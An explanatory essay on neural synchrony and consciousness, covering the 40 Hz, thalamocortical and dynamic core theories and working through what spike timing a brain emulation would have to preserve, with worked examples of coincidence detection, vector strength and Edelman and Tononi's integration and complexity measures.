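# Neural synchrony, the dynamic core and the spike timing a conscious brain emulation would need

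## Spikes, rhythms and the levels at which a brain can be emulated

Neural synchrony occurs when nerve cells signal together, or with a fixed lag, more often than chance would produce. Since about 1990, several theories have tied consciousness to it. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that rhythms near 40 cycles per second (40 Hz) bind the separately processed features of a scene into one perceived object. Rodolfo Llinás linked consciousness to resonance between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain through which most sensory signals pass. Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi proposed that consciousness depends on a "dynamic core", a shifting cluster of neuronal groups that is both integrated and highly differentiated.

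These theories bear on whole brain emulation, the project of building a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain. Nobody has built one for a mammal. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the work on mice and humans as still at the proof-of-concept stage. Any such model will leave things out, and precise timing is hard to preserve. If consciousness depends on particular neurons firing together within a few milliseconds, a model that tracks only how often each neuron fires might talk and act like the person it copies but have no experience. Whether that follows depends on which kind of synchrony matters, what it does, and what the model leaves out.

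### Spikes and firing rates

A neuron holds a voltage across its membrane. Signals arriving at its synapses, the junctions where other neurons contact it, push that voltage up or down. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron emits a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that runs down the axon (the cell's output fibre) to the next set of synapses. A neuron's spikes all look much alike, so it transmits information mostly through their timing and number.

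The firing rate is the number of spikes per second, averaged over some window, and it can change greatly with the length of that window. A neuron that spikes once every 25 ms has a rate of 40 spikes per second over a full second. Over windows of 5 ms, its rate jumps between 200 and zero, because each window holds either one spike or none. So a model that "keeps firing rates" might keep a one-second average, which loses the 40 Hz rhythm, or rates over windows so short that they hardly differ from a list of spike times.

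### Fields, rhythms and phase

Neurons also produce electrical signals outside themselves. Currents that run along axons and dendrites (the cell's input branches) return through the surrounding fluid, where an electrode picks up the sum from all the cells nearby. This signal, called the local field potential, is about 0.1 to 1 millivolt. *Multimodal Modeling of Neural Network Activity*, a paper on software that calculates such signals, describes a simulated column of cortex in which synchronous spiking appeared as swings of close to 0.5 millivolt. Electroencephalography (EEG) records a related signal from much larger populations of neurons through the scalp.

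When the summed activity rises and falls regularly, it forms a population oscillation, described by its frequency (cycles per second), amplitude (the size of the swing) and phase (the point in the cycle at a given moment). The gamma band covers roughly 30 to 100 Hz, and one cycle at 40 Hz lasts 25 ms. Gallotto, Sack and colleagues (2017) explain in *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness* that amplitude depends on how many cells fire, how often they fire and how closely together, so a stronger gamma rhythm does not by itself show that neurons have become more synchronous. For two signals, phase consistency is more informative. It measures how stable the phase difference between them stays across trials or over time.

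The same idea applies to single spikes. To measure how tightly a neuron follows a rhythm, researchers note the phase φ at which each of its N spikes occurs, treat each phase as an arrow of length one pointing in that direction around a circle, and average the arrows:

$$R = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{i\varphi_k}\right|$$

This measure, the vector strength, equals 1 when every spike falls at the same phase and approaches 0 when spikes spread evenly over the cycle. Wilson, Higgs and colleagues (2018) point out in *Oscillations and Spike Entrainment* that a neuron that fires twice per cycle, at opposite phases, also scores near 0, even though its timing is perfect.

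Rhythms in the field potential can differ from the timing of spikes. Synaptic currents that arrive out of step may strongly affect individual neurons without adding up in the field potential. Within one region, only some cells may follow the rhythm. Wilson and colleagues note that in the striatum, a structure below the cortex, fast-spiking interneurons often lock to gamma while other cell types follow slower components. Because spikes travel between brain areas and the field potential does not, they treat field rhythms as informative only so far as they predict spikes. They allow some exceptions, in which neurons influence each other through the field.

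### Two trains with the same rate

A neuron's firing rate leaves out the timing of its spikes, which can determine whether another neuron fires. In a small example, neurons A and B each fire exactly once every 25 ms, or 40 times per second, and both send their spikes to neuron C. C fires only when a spike from A and a spike from B arrive within 5 ms of each other.

If the two trains are aligned, every spike from A coincides with one from B, and C fires 40 times a second. If B is delayed by half a cycle, each of its spikes arrives 12.5 ms from the nearest spike from A, and C never fires. The firing rates of A and B are the same in both cases.

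A model in which C receives only the firing rates of A and B, both 40 spikes a second, must produce the same output in both cases. Its builders might tune it to an average case in which A and B fire randomly and independently. Each A spike then has an expected 40 × 0.010 = 0.4 B spikes within 5 ms on either side. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about a third, so C fires roughly 13 times a second. That is about a third of the correct rate for the aligned trains and 13 spikes a second too many for the offset ones.

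The offset trains also show that the word "synchrony" is ambiguous. Each train has a vector strength of 1 against a 40 Hz rhythm, and the two stay exactly 180 degrees apart, so their phase consistency is perfect. Yet no two spikes coincide, and C would not fire. The pooled trains form 80 evenly spaced spikes a second, with no 40 Hz rhythm. An experimenter would therefore find the strongest possible coupling by measuring phase consistency, but nothing by measuring the pooled signal at 40 Hz.

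Methods for comparing real spike trains run into the same problem. *Time-resolved and time-scale adaptive measures of spike train synchrony* (2010) discusses the ISI-distance, which compares the intervals between successive spikes. It captures similarity in firing-rate profiles well but tracks changes in the share of coincident spikes poorly. It would give A and B a distance of zero whether they were aligned or offset, because every interval in both trains is 25 ms.

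In real neurons too, an oscillating input can shift the timing of a cell's spikes without changing its firing rate, according to Wilson and colleagues. The 5 ms limit is only a convenience of the example. *Quantifying spike train synchrony and directionality* (2025) points out that judging whether two spikes coincide requires looking at the local context, and describes a method whose coincidence window narrows as local firing rates rise. Pyramidal neurons, the most common excitatory cells of the cortex, respond strongly when one of their own spikes travels back into the dendrites and meets new synaptic input there. In *The Time Window for Generation of Dendritic Spikes*, Ledergerber and Larkum (2012) found in rats that the time window for this also depends on the cell's cortical layer.

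### Emulations from coarse to fine

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap written at Oxford University, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from emulation, which mimics its internal causal dynamics "at some suitable level of description". Most of the difficulty lies in choosing that level. They list eleven levels, from high-level modules in the style of classic AI down to quantum interactions. Four kinds of model matter for the question of spike timing.

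A *mean-field model* describes a whole population by a few averaged variables, such as its mean firing rate, and does not represent individual neurons. This makes it more practical than a model that simulates individual neurons' spikes. Spiking models now reach the scale of a whole fly brain and even a human hemisphere, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of mean-field methods, describes them as computationally demanding, hard to fit to an individual and unsuited to repeated runs with varied parameters.

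A *rate-coded emulation* has a separate unit for each neuron or small group of neurons, and the units transmit only firing rates, not individual spikes. In Sandberg and Bostrom's list it belongs with the mean-field model at the third level, where time-averages represent the activity of neurons or groups of neurons.

An *event-abstracted emulation* records which neuron fired each spike and when, but discards the voltage waveform and the surrounding field. It is usually built from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each has a single voltage that accumulates input and leaks back towards rest. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron registers a spike and the voltage resets. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one millisecond of such a neuron's activity takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations.

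A *detailed biophysical emulation* simulates the ion channels and currents of a neuron's membrane, and often the cell's branching shape, which it divides into compartments. It leaves out most of the underlying molecular machinery. Simulating even an unbranched cell with Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's standard equations takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per simulated millisecond.

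These are often alternative models of the same tissue. *The scientific case for brain simulations* (2019) describes how researchers can model one column of rat cortex, the patch that processes a single whisker, with multicompartment neurons, integrate-and-fire neurons, or firing-rate units that each stand for a population. The simpler version sometimes does well. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that a network of 230,000 neurons modelled on mouse visual cortex, about 50,000 of them biophysically detailed, gave results consistent with a version made entirely of point neurons, which have no spatial structure. This is encouraging for event-abstracted emulation, but it only compares one model with another, and it does not test the step from spikes to rates.

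Anyone who builds a coarse model hopes for what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, where at some level the larger, slower dynamics no longer depend on the details of the smaller, faster ones. Scale separation fails for A and B, because C's output depends on a difference of 12.5 ms that the rates do not capture. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, participants generally put the likely level for emulation between spiking networks and models that include the cell's chemistry, though a few were more optimistic and a few less. They were judging what would reproduce a brain's function. The workshop set theories of mind aside, and Zanichelli and colleagues also leave consciousness out of their report. Engineering opinion about the right level therefore doesn't settle what a theory of consciousness requires.

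### What a theory might require

A theory that ties consciousness to synchrony could be making any of three claims, and they differ a lot in what they exclude.

Under the *population-level requirement*, consciousness needs the right rhythms in population activity. A mean-field model can meet this requirement if its averaging window is much shorter than 25 ms, because an averaged variable can then rise and fall 40 times a second, as the activity of a real population can. A rate-coded emulation can meet it on the same condition.

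The *spike-level requirement* is that particular neurons fire together within a few milliseconds. Mean-field models cannot meet it because they do not represent individual neurons. Rate-coded emulations cannot meet it either, unless they compute rates over windows so short that the rates amount to spike times. Event-abstracted emulations can meet it if the software times each spike accurately enough.

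Under the *physical-time requirement*, the synchrony must hold among real physical events. An emulation on an ordinary computer may fail this requirement however detailed the model is, because the processor can compute two spikes one after the other in wall-clock time even if they occur at the same instant of simulated time (the time that passes inside the emulation). Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful even if it runs at a different speed from the brain, so a detailed biophysical emulation could meet their standard and fail this one.

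Modellers can calculate the local field potential that a network of point neurons would produce, but in an event-abstracted emulation this field is only a readout and has no effect on the neurons. If fields in the brain merely result from neural signalling, omitting their effects is harmless. *Influence of extracellular oscillations on neural communication*, a modelling paper, argues against the common view that fields are a by-product. If they do shift spike timing enough to matter, an emulation without them could get the spikes themselves wrong.

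### What synchrony might be doing

Even if synchrony accompanied consciousness in every experiment, the two could be related in different ways. Synchrony might be part of what an experience consists of, a cause or enabling condition of whatever the experience consists of, or a by-product of the same circuits. Gallotto and colleagues draw nearly the same distinctions when they sort the neural correlates of consciousness, the minimal neural activity jointly sufficient for an experience, into substrates, prerequisites and consequences. They add that activity occurring before an experience begins can be a prerequisite for it, but never its substrate or its consequence.

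Cariani and Baker (2022), in *Time Is of the Essence*, distinguish functions for which synchrony or oscillation is obligatory from those it only helps and those for which it is superfluous. Precisely timed spikes are obligatory for locating a sound by the tiny difference in its arrival time at the two ears. In insect smell, oscillations seem only to help, since drugs that abolish them impair fine discrimination between odours but spare coarse discrimination. Such experiments need careful interpretation, because an intervention that removes the rhythm may also disrupt other responses.

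Whether a timing requirement rules out an emulation depends on the role synchrony plays in consciousness. If synchrony merely accompanies consciousness, a rate-coded emulation can omit it without losing anything that matters. If synchrony is a cause, another mechanism might produce the same effect. In the example, a modeller could give C a third input that records whether A and B are aligned, and C would then respond correctly with no spikes anywhere in the model. If coincident spikes are a constituent of consciousness, this substitute fails because it reproduces their effects without the spikes themselves. The physical-time requirement also seems to matter only if the spikes are a constituent, since a cause inside an emulation needs to produce its effects only in simulated time, which it can do at any processor speed.

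Gallotto and colleagues distinguish state consciousness, the overall level that differs between wakefulness, coma and anaesthesia, from content consciousness, the particular experiences a conscious being has, such as seeing blue or hearing a trumpet. Evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other. For example, a rhythm might distinguish seen words from unseen ones in people who are awake throughout, but not distinguish waking from sleep. If synchrony matters only for binding, an emulation without it might still be awake, but the colours and shapes it experienced would not join into objects. If synchrony sets the level of consciousness, the same emulation would have no experience.

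## The 40 Hz and thalamocortical theories: what they say about timing

The idea that synchrony binds features began as a theory of perception and was applied to consciousness only later. In 1981 Christoph von der Malsburg, a theorist of neural networks, was trying to explain how a limited number of neurons could represent an almost unlimited number of objects. Reserving one "cardinal" cell for each combination of features would take more cells than the brain has. As Shadlen and Movshon (1999) recount in *Synchrony Unbound*, he proposed instead that each neuron sends two signals at once. Its firing rate shows how well the stimulus matches the features it responds to, and the timing of its spikes shows which object it is currently helping to represent. Neurons representing the same object would spike within about 3 ms of one another, and any of them could join a different group a moment later.

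Suppose a scene contains a red horizontal bar and a green vertical one, and a brain has one neuron for each of the four features. All four neurons fire at 40 spikes per second. If the bars swap colours, the same four neurons fire at the same rates, so the rates can't distinguish the two scenes. In von der Malsburg's scheme, the red neuron spikes in step with the horizontal one in the first scene and with the vertical one in the second. Wolf Singer, in *Cortical Dynamics*, calls the general difficulty of telling apart groups of neurons that are active at the same time the "superposition catastrophe". Shadlen and Movshon think that matching colour to orientation at a single spot is fairly easy to explain, because the visual cortex maps the visual field and location can label which colour goes with which orientation. They find it much harder to explain how the brain joins contours scattered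 across a wide scene.

### Rhythms in the visual cortex of cats

In the late 1980s two groups, one around Charles Gray and Singer and the other around Reinhard Eckhorn, reported synchrony of roughly this kind in the visual cortex of cats. When a bar of light moved across a neuron's receptive field (the patch of visual space to which it responds), the local field potential oscillated at 35 to 45 Hz, and nearby neurons tended to spike near its most negative point. Gray and his colleagues then compared activity at two sites about 7 mm apart. The correlation was strongest when a single long bar crossed both receptive fields, weaker when two separate bars moved in the same direction, and weakest when they moved in opposite directions. The neurons seemed to synchronise when responding to one object.

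This synchrony was looser than von der Malsburg's theory required. According to Shadlen and Movshon, experimenters typically counted spikes as synchronous if they fell within 10 to 20 ms of each other, and some accepted correlation peaks 50 ms wide or more. Spikes that coincide this loosely may do little more than follow the same 25 ms cycle.

Shadlen and Movshon had other doubts about the evidence. Only two of the many recorded pairs were published as examples of the single-bar effect. A long bar excites the neurons between the two sites as well, and those neurons could link the sites without any binding. Singer's laboratory and a few others found oscillations in about half their recordings, while most laboratories found them in 2 to 5 per cent. Most of the cats were under light anaesthesia, although Gray and colleagues had seen similar oscillations in alert cats.

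### From attention to working memory

Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, based a theory of visual awareness on these findings, which they described as more a research programme than a detailed model. Revonsuo and Newman (1999), in *Binding and Consciousness*, credit them as the first to connect binding explicitly with consciousness.

In Crick and Koch's account, the objects in view first excite neurons in many cortical areas, some of which respond to motion and others to colour or form. They suggest that the brain keeps a map, perhaps partly in the thalamus, of how conspicuous each place in the scene is, and that attention then selects only the most conspicuous place. Feedback from the map returns to the separate feature areas, where it starts or synchronises oscillations in the neurons that respond to whatever is at that place. Those neurons fire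 together at around 40 Hz, which joins the features they respond to into one object. The object then enters working memory, which holds a handful of items for a few seconds.

Synchrony matters here mainly because of its effect on other neurons. Spikes that arrive at a cell together push its voltage further than the same number spread over time, and a 40 Hz rhythm may set off resonances elsewhere. Crick and Koch were attracted to the idea that the oscillations themselves switch on working memory, but they admitted it had no experimental support. They doubted that the neurons holding an item in memory would have to oscillate, since people can remember something without being vividly conscious of it the whole time.

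Crick and Koch require only loose timing. They propose that the relevant neurons fire in "semi-synchrony", probably at 40 to 70 Hz. "40 Hz" is their shorthand for any frequency between 35 and 75 Hz, so one cycle lasts between 13 and 29 ms. They say that the neurons' phases must be synchronised for the rhythm to be effective, but don't give a figure for how closely. They consider correlated firing the main theoretical requirement, and oscillation probably the easiest way to achieve it. In their account, the oscillations encode no additional information, except in so far as they join existing information into a coherent percept. They also remark that computers depend on precisely detailed pulse-coded messages, and that there is no convincing evidence that the brain does.

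In Crick and Koch's theory, only some binding depends on synchrony. Genes and early development wire in some bindings; a neuron that responds to a line, for example, has already joined the points along it. Long practice establishes others, such as those that make up the letters of a familiar alphabet. Synchrony is for temporary binding, which joins features in combinations that may be entirely new. They also suggest, very tentatively, that there is a "fleeting awareness" tied to iconic memory, the large visual store that fades within about half a second. This awareness would contain only features bound by wiring or long practice. If they are right, an emulation without synchrony might still have fleeting awareness of a scene but lack the fuller awareness of an object that comes with attention.

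### Stronger claims: milliseconds and the thalamus

Andreas Engel, Singer and their colleagues gave synchrony a larger role. In *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* (1999), a reply to critics, they suggested that only well-synchronised responses can contribute to perception, and that synchrony may be one of the necessary conditions for awareness. Engel and Singer then proposed in *Temporal binding and the neural correlates of sensory awareness* (2001) that synchrony "with a precision in the millisecond range" may be crucial for conscious processing, and might also be involved in arousal, attention and working memory. Crick and Koch had used synchrony to explain which objects a person is aware of. By including arousal, Engel and Singer brought in the question of whether the person is conscious at all. "Millisecond range" is vague, however, and experimenters were using windows of up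 to 20 ms.

Singer argues that such fine timing allows neurons to be read quickly. Cortical neurons fire slowly, so a cell receiving their signals might need several hundred milliseconds to detect which ones have raised their rates, whereas synchronous spikes stand out at once. In the extreme case, he writes in *Cortical Dynamics*, even a single spike can be marked as part of a group if it is synchronised to within milliseconds. He adds that the processes by which synapses strengthen or weaken with experience are sensitive to correlations on the same scale, so the brain must register fine timing at least when it learns. This supports the view that timing matters to the brain, but it doesn't show that awareness depends on it from moment to moment.

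Llinás looked for the source of the rhythm in loops that run between the thalamus and the cortex. "Specific" thalamic nuclei relay a particular sense, such as sight or touch, to the cortical area that handles it. "Nonspecific" nuclei send their output widely across the cortex. Revonsuo and Newman describe the version of the theory that Llinás published with Denis Paré in 1996, in which both kinds of loop generate 40 Hz oscillations. The specific loops supply the sensory fragments of experience, and the nonspecific loops supply a "temporal context" that helps to bind them. Binding occurs when the two inputs reach the cortex together. The two kinds of loop correspond to neurons A and B in the earlier example.

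For this to work, input from the two loops must overlap within a fraction of a 25 ms cycle. Which thalamic cells fire seems to matter little, as long as enough of them fire in that part of the cycle. Revonsuo and Newman aren't sure that the thalamic theory conflicts with Crick and Koch's or Singer's, since all three give some role to both connections within the cortex and loops through the thalamus.

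The psychologist Lawrence Ward placed experience in the thalamus. According to his thalamic dynamic core theory, published in 2011, the cortex does the computing and people are conscious only of the results. The experience arises from synchronised activity in the dendrites of thalamic neurons. The reticular nucleus, a thin layer of inhibitory cells around the thalamus, helps to coordinate this activity. Ward's theory shares part of its name with Edelman and Tononi's but confines the core to a much smaller part of the brain. An event-abstracted emulation usually has no dendrites, so it could reproduce every spike and still leave out the activity that Ward identifies with experience.

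### Objections to binding by synchrony

Shadlen and Movshon argue that synchrony could at most signal which features belong together, and that the theory doesn't explain how the brain works this out. They use a picture of overlapping arrows, in which two stretches of edge lie in line and share a colour but belong to different arrows. Neurons early in the visual system respond only to small patches of the picture, so they would wrongly group the two edges. To separate the edges, the brain must work out which surface lies in front and may need knowledge of objects, and both depend on higher visual areas. Those areas would then have to make the right early neurons synchronise, and the known feedback connections look far too coarse for that. Crick and Koch had already conceded that choosing which neurons should oscillate together is probably not easy.

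Singer's partial answer is that neurons whose features have often occurred together develop stronger connections, which help the network settle into a grouping without top-down instructions. On this view, synchrony emerges from the same interactions that compute the grouping. Singer also says such networks can handle new combinations. But it is harder to see how learned connections would group the arrows correctly, because the misleading cues of alignment and shared colour are also the most familiar.

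The theory must also explain how other neurons read the signal. If a particular cell fires only when a particular group fires together, it is a cardinal cell, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary. If a whole population responds by changing its firing rates, the result no longer carries the tags. In *Cortical Dynamics*, Singer replies that this would be a problem only if processing ended in single cells at the top of a hierarchy. He believes that information stays spread over many neurons from the senses to the muscles, so one synchronised group can set off another without any single cell reading it.

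Chance coincidences are a more serious problem, because they determine how precise synchrony would have to be. Shadlen and Movshon imagine a neuron with ten inputs, each firing at random 10 times a second. Together the inputs deliver 100 spikes a second, an average of 0.5 in any 5 ms. The probability that at least three more spikes arrive within 5 ms of a given one is

$$P = 1 - e^{-0.5}\left(1 + 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.014$$

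Four spikes would therefore coincide by chance only about once a second, rarely enough for the coincidence to be informative. But real cortical neurons have 3,000 to 10,000 synapses, and Shadlen and Movshon estimate conservatively that each neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for every spike it emits. If a neuron fires 10 times a second and receives 300 spikes for each one it emits, about 15 arrive every 5 ms. Nearly every spike then coincides with others, so the coincidence is not informative.

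A window of 1 ms or less would make synchrony distinctive again, but Shadlen and Movshon knew of no evidence that cortical neurons can respond selectively to inputs that closely timed, and experimenters had rarely reported synchrony that precise. The theory therefore seemed to need more precision than anyone had shown the cortex to use. Singer's observation that synchronous inputs are especially good at making a neuron fire doesn't solve this problem, because chance coincidences would have the same effect.

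A sudden change in the scene can also make many neurons start firing within a few milliseconds of one another without any binding, and the brain would have to distinguish this from synchrony that marks an object. Finally, a 25 ms cycle with a precision of 5 to 10 ms has room for only two to five separate groups, which Shadlen and Movshon consider a small gain in information. Crick and Koch had seen a similar limit as an advantage of their theory, since it might explain why people can attend to so few things at once.

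Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels reject the assumption that consciousness needs large-scale binding. In Revonsuo and Newman's summary, Zeki and Bartels hold that separate visual systems each produce their own "microconsciousness", for instance of colour or motion, and that binding need not be synchronous. If they are right, isolated sensations could survive in an emulation that had lost all large-scale synchrony.

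### What the theorists gave up

By 2003 the founders of the 40 Hz theory no longer thought that synchronised firing, including the 40 Hz oscillations, was a sufficient condition for the neural correlate of consciousness. They now proposed that "coalitions", groups of neurons that support one another's activity, compete, and that the winner holds the content of experience for a while. In their account, the features of an object are bound because the neurons representing them belong to the same coalition.

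Synchrony kept a smaller role in this picture. It probably helps a forming coalition beat its rivals, but the coalition may not need it after winning. The pair did not settle on what distinguishes conscious activity from the rest. It might be synchronised firing, a sustained high firing rate, firing in bursts, or the activity of a special type of neuron.

They added that a very simple scene, such as a single bar in an empty field, may involve no real competition and so produce no synchronised firing. This is hard to reconcile with the cat experiments that had inspired their theory, in which a single bar produced the strongest synchrony. The synchrony in those experiments may reflect something other than the competition in the revised theory.

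In *The Ongoing Search for the Neuronal Correlate of Consciousness*, Singer also concedes that oscillations and synchrony are as much a part of ordinary neural processing as changes in firing rate. They can't be the neural correlate of consciousness without further specification, even if consciousness never occurs without them. A local rise in synchrony probably just makes a signal more conspicuous to other areas. He still proposes that the spatial scale, precision and stability of synchrony may indicate whether processing is conscious, and he expects awareness when synchrony extends across widely separated areas.

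He explains the function of this synchrony by how the rhythm affects neurons' excitability. During each cycle, a neuron first responds readily to input, and then inhibition makes it unresponsive. Two groups of neurons can communicate well if their rhythms are aligned so that spikes from one arrive while the other is receptive. Changing the alignment changes which groups can communicate, without changing the wiring between them.

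Critics have also objected that cortical rhythms are too unstable to function reliably. Singer considers this instability an advantage, and his account of awareness suggests why. People looking around move their eyes about four times a second, so a group of neurons representing one view has about 250 ms, or ten cycles at 40 Hz, to form and dissolve.

### How the theories bear on the three requirements

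Von der Malsburg's proposal, with its 3 ms window, best fits the spike-level requirement, but he presented it as a theory of perception. Among the works on consciousness, *Temporal binding and the neural correlates of sensory awareness* comes closest to that requirement.

The 1990 theory of Crick and Koch is harder to classify, but it seems to support a population-level requirement, provided that the populations are small and specific. Although Crick and Koch write about the spikes of particular neurons, the loose timing they describe seems to require only that the groups of neurons representing one object become active together for part of each cycle. A rate-coded emulation could do this if it had separate units for each feature at each location and averaged over about 5 ms. A mean-field model with one variable for a whole visual area could not, because it could not include some of the area's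 neurons in the rhythm and leave others out.

Llinás's theory also supports the population-level requirement, since it depends on two sets of thalamic inputs coinciding within the cycle. Ward's does too, but in his theory the synchrony occurs in dendrites, so an emulation would have to represent them.

The 2003 theory imposes none of the three requirements, because synchrony only helps a coalition of neurons to win, and some other advantage might do the same. Fine timing could still matter to an emulation of a particular person, because the theory allows that the earliest spike to reach a group of neurons may sometimes have an advantage over spikes arriving shortly afterwards. An emulation that ignored such differences in timing might be conscious, but of different things from the person it copied.

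In his later work, Singer treats large-scale synchrony as a sign of consciousness. This synchrony is a property of populations, and he sets no minimum precision for it. If neurons are receptive for about half of each 40 Hz cycle, signals between groups must arrive within roughly 12 ms, which a rate-coded emulation with short windows could represent. But it could not represent the single spikes that Singer thinks synchrony might mark as belonging to a group.

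None of these theorists proposes the physical-time requirement. They were writing about brains, where the neurons that fire together in the theory also fire together in physical time. Crick and Koch look forward to machines with complex, rapidly changing and highly parallel activity, and think that building and understanding them may remove much of the mystery of consciousness. They don't discuss whether activity that is parallel only in simulated time would qualify.

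## The dynamic core: its measures and its timescale

The 40 Hz theorists started from a rhythm recorded in the cortex and asked what it might do, whereas Edelman and Tononi started from two features of experience. Each conscious scene is integrated, because a person experiences it as a whole, and differentiated, because it is one of a vast number of scenes the person could have experienced instead. Their dynamic core hypothesis, published in 1998, requires the neural activity behind the scene to be integrated and differentiated too. It includes statistical measures and a timescale but does not single out a frequency.

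### Reentry and the core

The groups of neurons in the core stay in contact through reentry, continuous two-way signalling between brain areas over reciprocal connections. Edelman introduced the idea in the late 1970s. Edelman and Gally (2013), in *Reentry*, define it as a process in which two local populations of excitatory neurons stimulate each other at the same time. A neuron doesn't need a connection back from the particular cell it contacts. Edelman and Gally also distinguish reentry from engineering feedback. A thermostat, for example, compares actual and desired temperatures and sends a correction along a fixed path. Reentrant signals travel in both directions at once over many parallel paths, with no preset target, and acquire their significance through experience.

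Because this definition concerns populations, a mean-field model in which two populations excite each other already has reentry, although it contains no individual spikes.

The anatomy supports the idea fairly well. Edelman and Gally acknowledge that brain scans can't show which way the fibres between two cortical areas run, but in the few cases researchers have traced directly, most bundles ran both ways. Some of these connections matter more than others. People without an intact corpus callosum, the bridge of fibres between the hemispheres, develop almost normally, but animals can't survive without working connections between the cortex and the thalamus.

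*On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics*, a review, restates the 1998 dynamic core hypothesis that a group of neurons can contribute directly to conscious experience only if it belongs to a distributed cluster that is highly differentiated and achieves high integration in hundreds of milliseconds. The cluster's members interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain, and its pattern of activity must be selected from a very large repertoire in less than a second. The core shifts, so a group of neurons may belong to it at one moment and not at the next.

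### Measuring integration and differentiation

Edelman and Tononi's measures all use entropy, H, which is higher when a system's states are more varied and less predictable. For a system X of n units, each of which might be a neuron or a whole group of neurons, integration is the difference between the entropies of the separate units and the entropy of the whole:

$$I(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(x_i)-H(X)$$

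If the units vary independently, their individual entropies add up to the entropy of the whole, and integration, I(X), is zero. Any statistical dependence among the units lowers the entropy of the whole and so raises I(X).

A subset A of the units may also depend on the remaining units, X − A. The mutual information between them measures how much the state of one reveals about the state of the other:

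$$MI(A;\,X-A)=H(A)+H(X-A)-H(X)$$

The cluster index is the ratio of the two quantities:

$$CI(A)=\frac{I(A)}{MI(A;\,X-A)}$$

A high value means that the units in A depend on one another much more than they depend on the rest of the system.

The cluster index does not measure differentiation. Neurons that all did exactly the same thing would be highly integrated, but together they would have very few states. Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman had already devised a measure for this in 1994, called neural complexity. For every subset size k up to half the system, a researcher averages the mutual information between subsets of that size and the remainder, and then adds up the averages:

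$$C_N(X)=\sum_{k=1}^{n/2}\left\langle MI(X^k_j;\,X-X^k_j)\right\rangle$$

Here X with the indices k and j is the j-th subset of size k, and the angle brackets denote the average over all subsets of that size. Complexity is high when each part of the system can take many states and those states affect the other parts.

Entropy is hard to estimate in general, but it has a simple form if the units' activity follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution:

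$$H(X)=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left((2\pi e)^n\,|\mathrm{COV}(X)|\right)$$

The term in vertical bars is the determinant of the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of units varies together. Putting the formula into the definitions above cancels the constants. If R is the matrix of correlations, integration becomes −½ ln|R|, and the mutual information between A and the rest B becomes ½ ln(|R_A||R_B|/|R|). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

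### Two pairs of units

Suppose that four units form two pairs. The correlation is 0.8 within each pair and 0.1 between units in different pairs. For one pair, the determinant is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so

$$I=-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.36\approx 0.511 \text{ nats}$$

The determinant for all four units is 0.128. The mutual information between one pair and the other is therefore

$$MI=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.36^2}{0.128}\approx 0.0062 \text{ nats}$$

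The cluster index is about 82. For a subset made of one unit from each pair, integration is only 0.005 nats, mutual information with the other two units is 1.02 nats, and the index is about 0.005. The index is therefore much higher for the correct grouping. By Edelman and Tononi's standard, these units form two clusters, with little linking them into a single core.

The neural complexity of the four units is 1.19 nats. If every unit were instead equally correlated with every other, at about 0.65, total integration would still be 1.03 nats, but complexity would fall to about 0.88 because the system would have lost its internal structure. If the uniform correlation rose to 0.8, complexity would be 1.45, higher than for the two pairs. A high value therefore doesn't prove that a system is differentiated unless the systems being compared are equally integrated.

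### Millisecond coincidences in 100 ms bins

These formulas do not refer to spikes. A researcher can apply them to brain scans, EEG signals or spike counts in 100 ms bins, and a criterion of hundreds of milliseconds seems to call for bins about that wide. But millisecond coincidences also affect the correlations in wide bins, so a rate-coded emulation might not match the brain on all these measures if its finer timing differed.

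Suppose that the four units are neurons, each firing 40 times a second on average, at random times. Of each neuron's 40 spikes, 28 coincide with a spike from its partner alone, four coincide with spikes from all three other neurons, and eight are its own. In 100 ms a neuron fires four spikes on average, and for random firing the variance of the count is also four. The 32 spikes a second that partners share contribute 3.2 to the covariance of their counts, so the correlation is 3.2/4 = 0.8. Between neurons in different pairs, it is 0.4/4 = 0.1. These are the correlations of the worked example, and they come entirely from coincident spikes. (The Gaussian formula is only approximate for counts this small.)

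In a rate-coded emulation, all four neurons have a steady rate of 40 spikes a second. If the emulation draws spikes independently for each neuron, for instance to drive a muscle model or to compare with a recording, every correlation falls to zero, and so do integration, mutual information and complexity. The emulation then has no cluster on a timescale of 100 ms, even though its firing rates are correct.

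Slow changes in rate would preserve only part of the integration. If the two partners' rates rose and fell together from one bin to the next, with a standard deviation of 10 spikes a second, the emulation would reproduce that shared variation. The variation would add 1 to both the variance and the covariance of the counts, giving a correlation of 1/5 = 0.2 and an integration of 0.02 nats, about a twenty-fifth of the original.

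Even weak correlations add up in larger groups. If 100 neurons each have a count variance of 4 and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their total count is 400 × (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 4,360. If the neurons fired independently, it would be 400, and the standard deviation would be less than a third as large. A mean-field model that averages these fluctuations away as noise would lose much of what one group could signal to another.

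Whether this matters depends on what "keeping firing rates" means. An emulation that reproduced the actual number of spikes each neuron fired in each bin would keep the correlations, because the counts include the shared spikes. One that kept only the expected number would lose them, unless a modeller added correlated noise. But a working emulation has no recorded counts to copy. It must generate its own, and these may depend on coincident spikes, as they did for neuron C in the earlier example.

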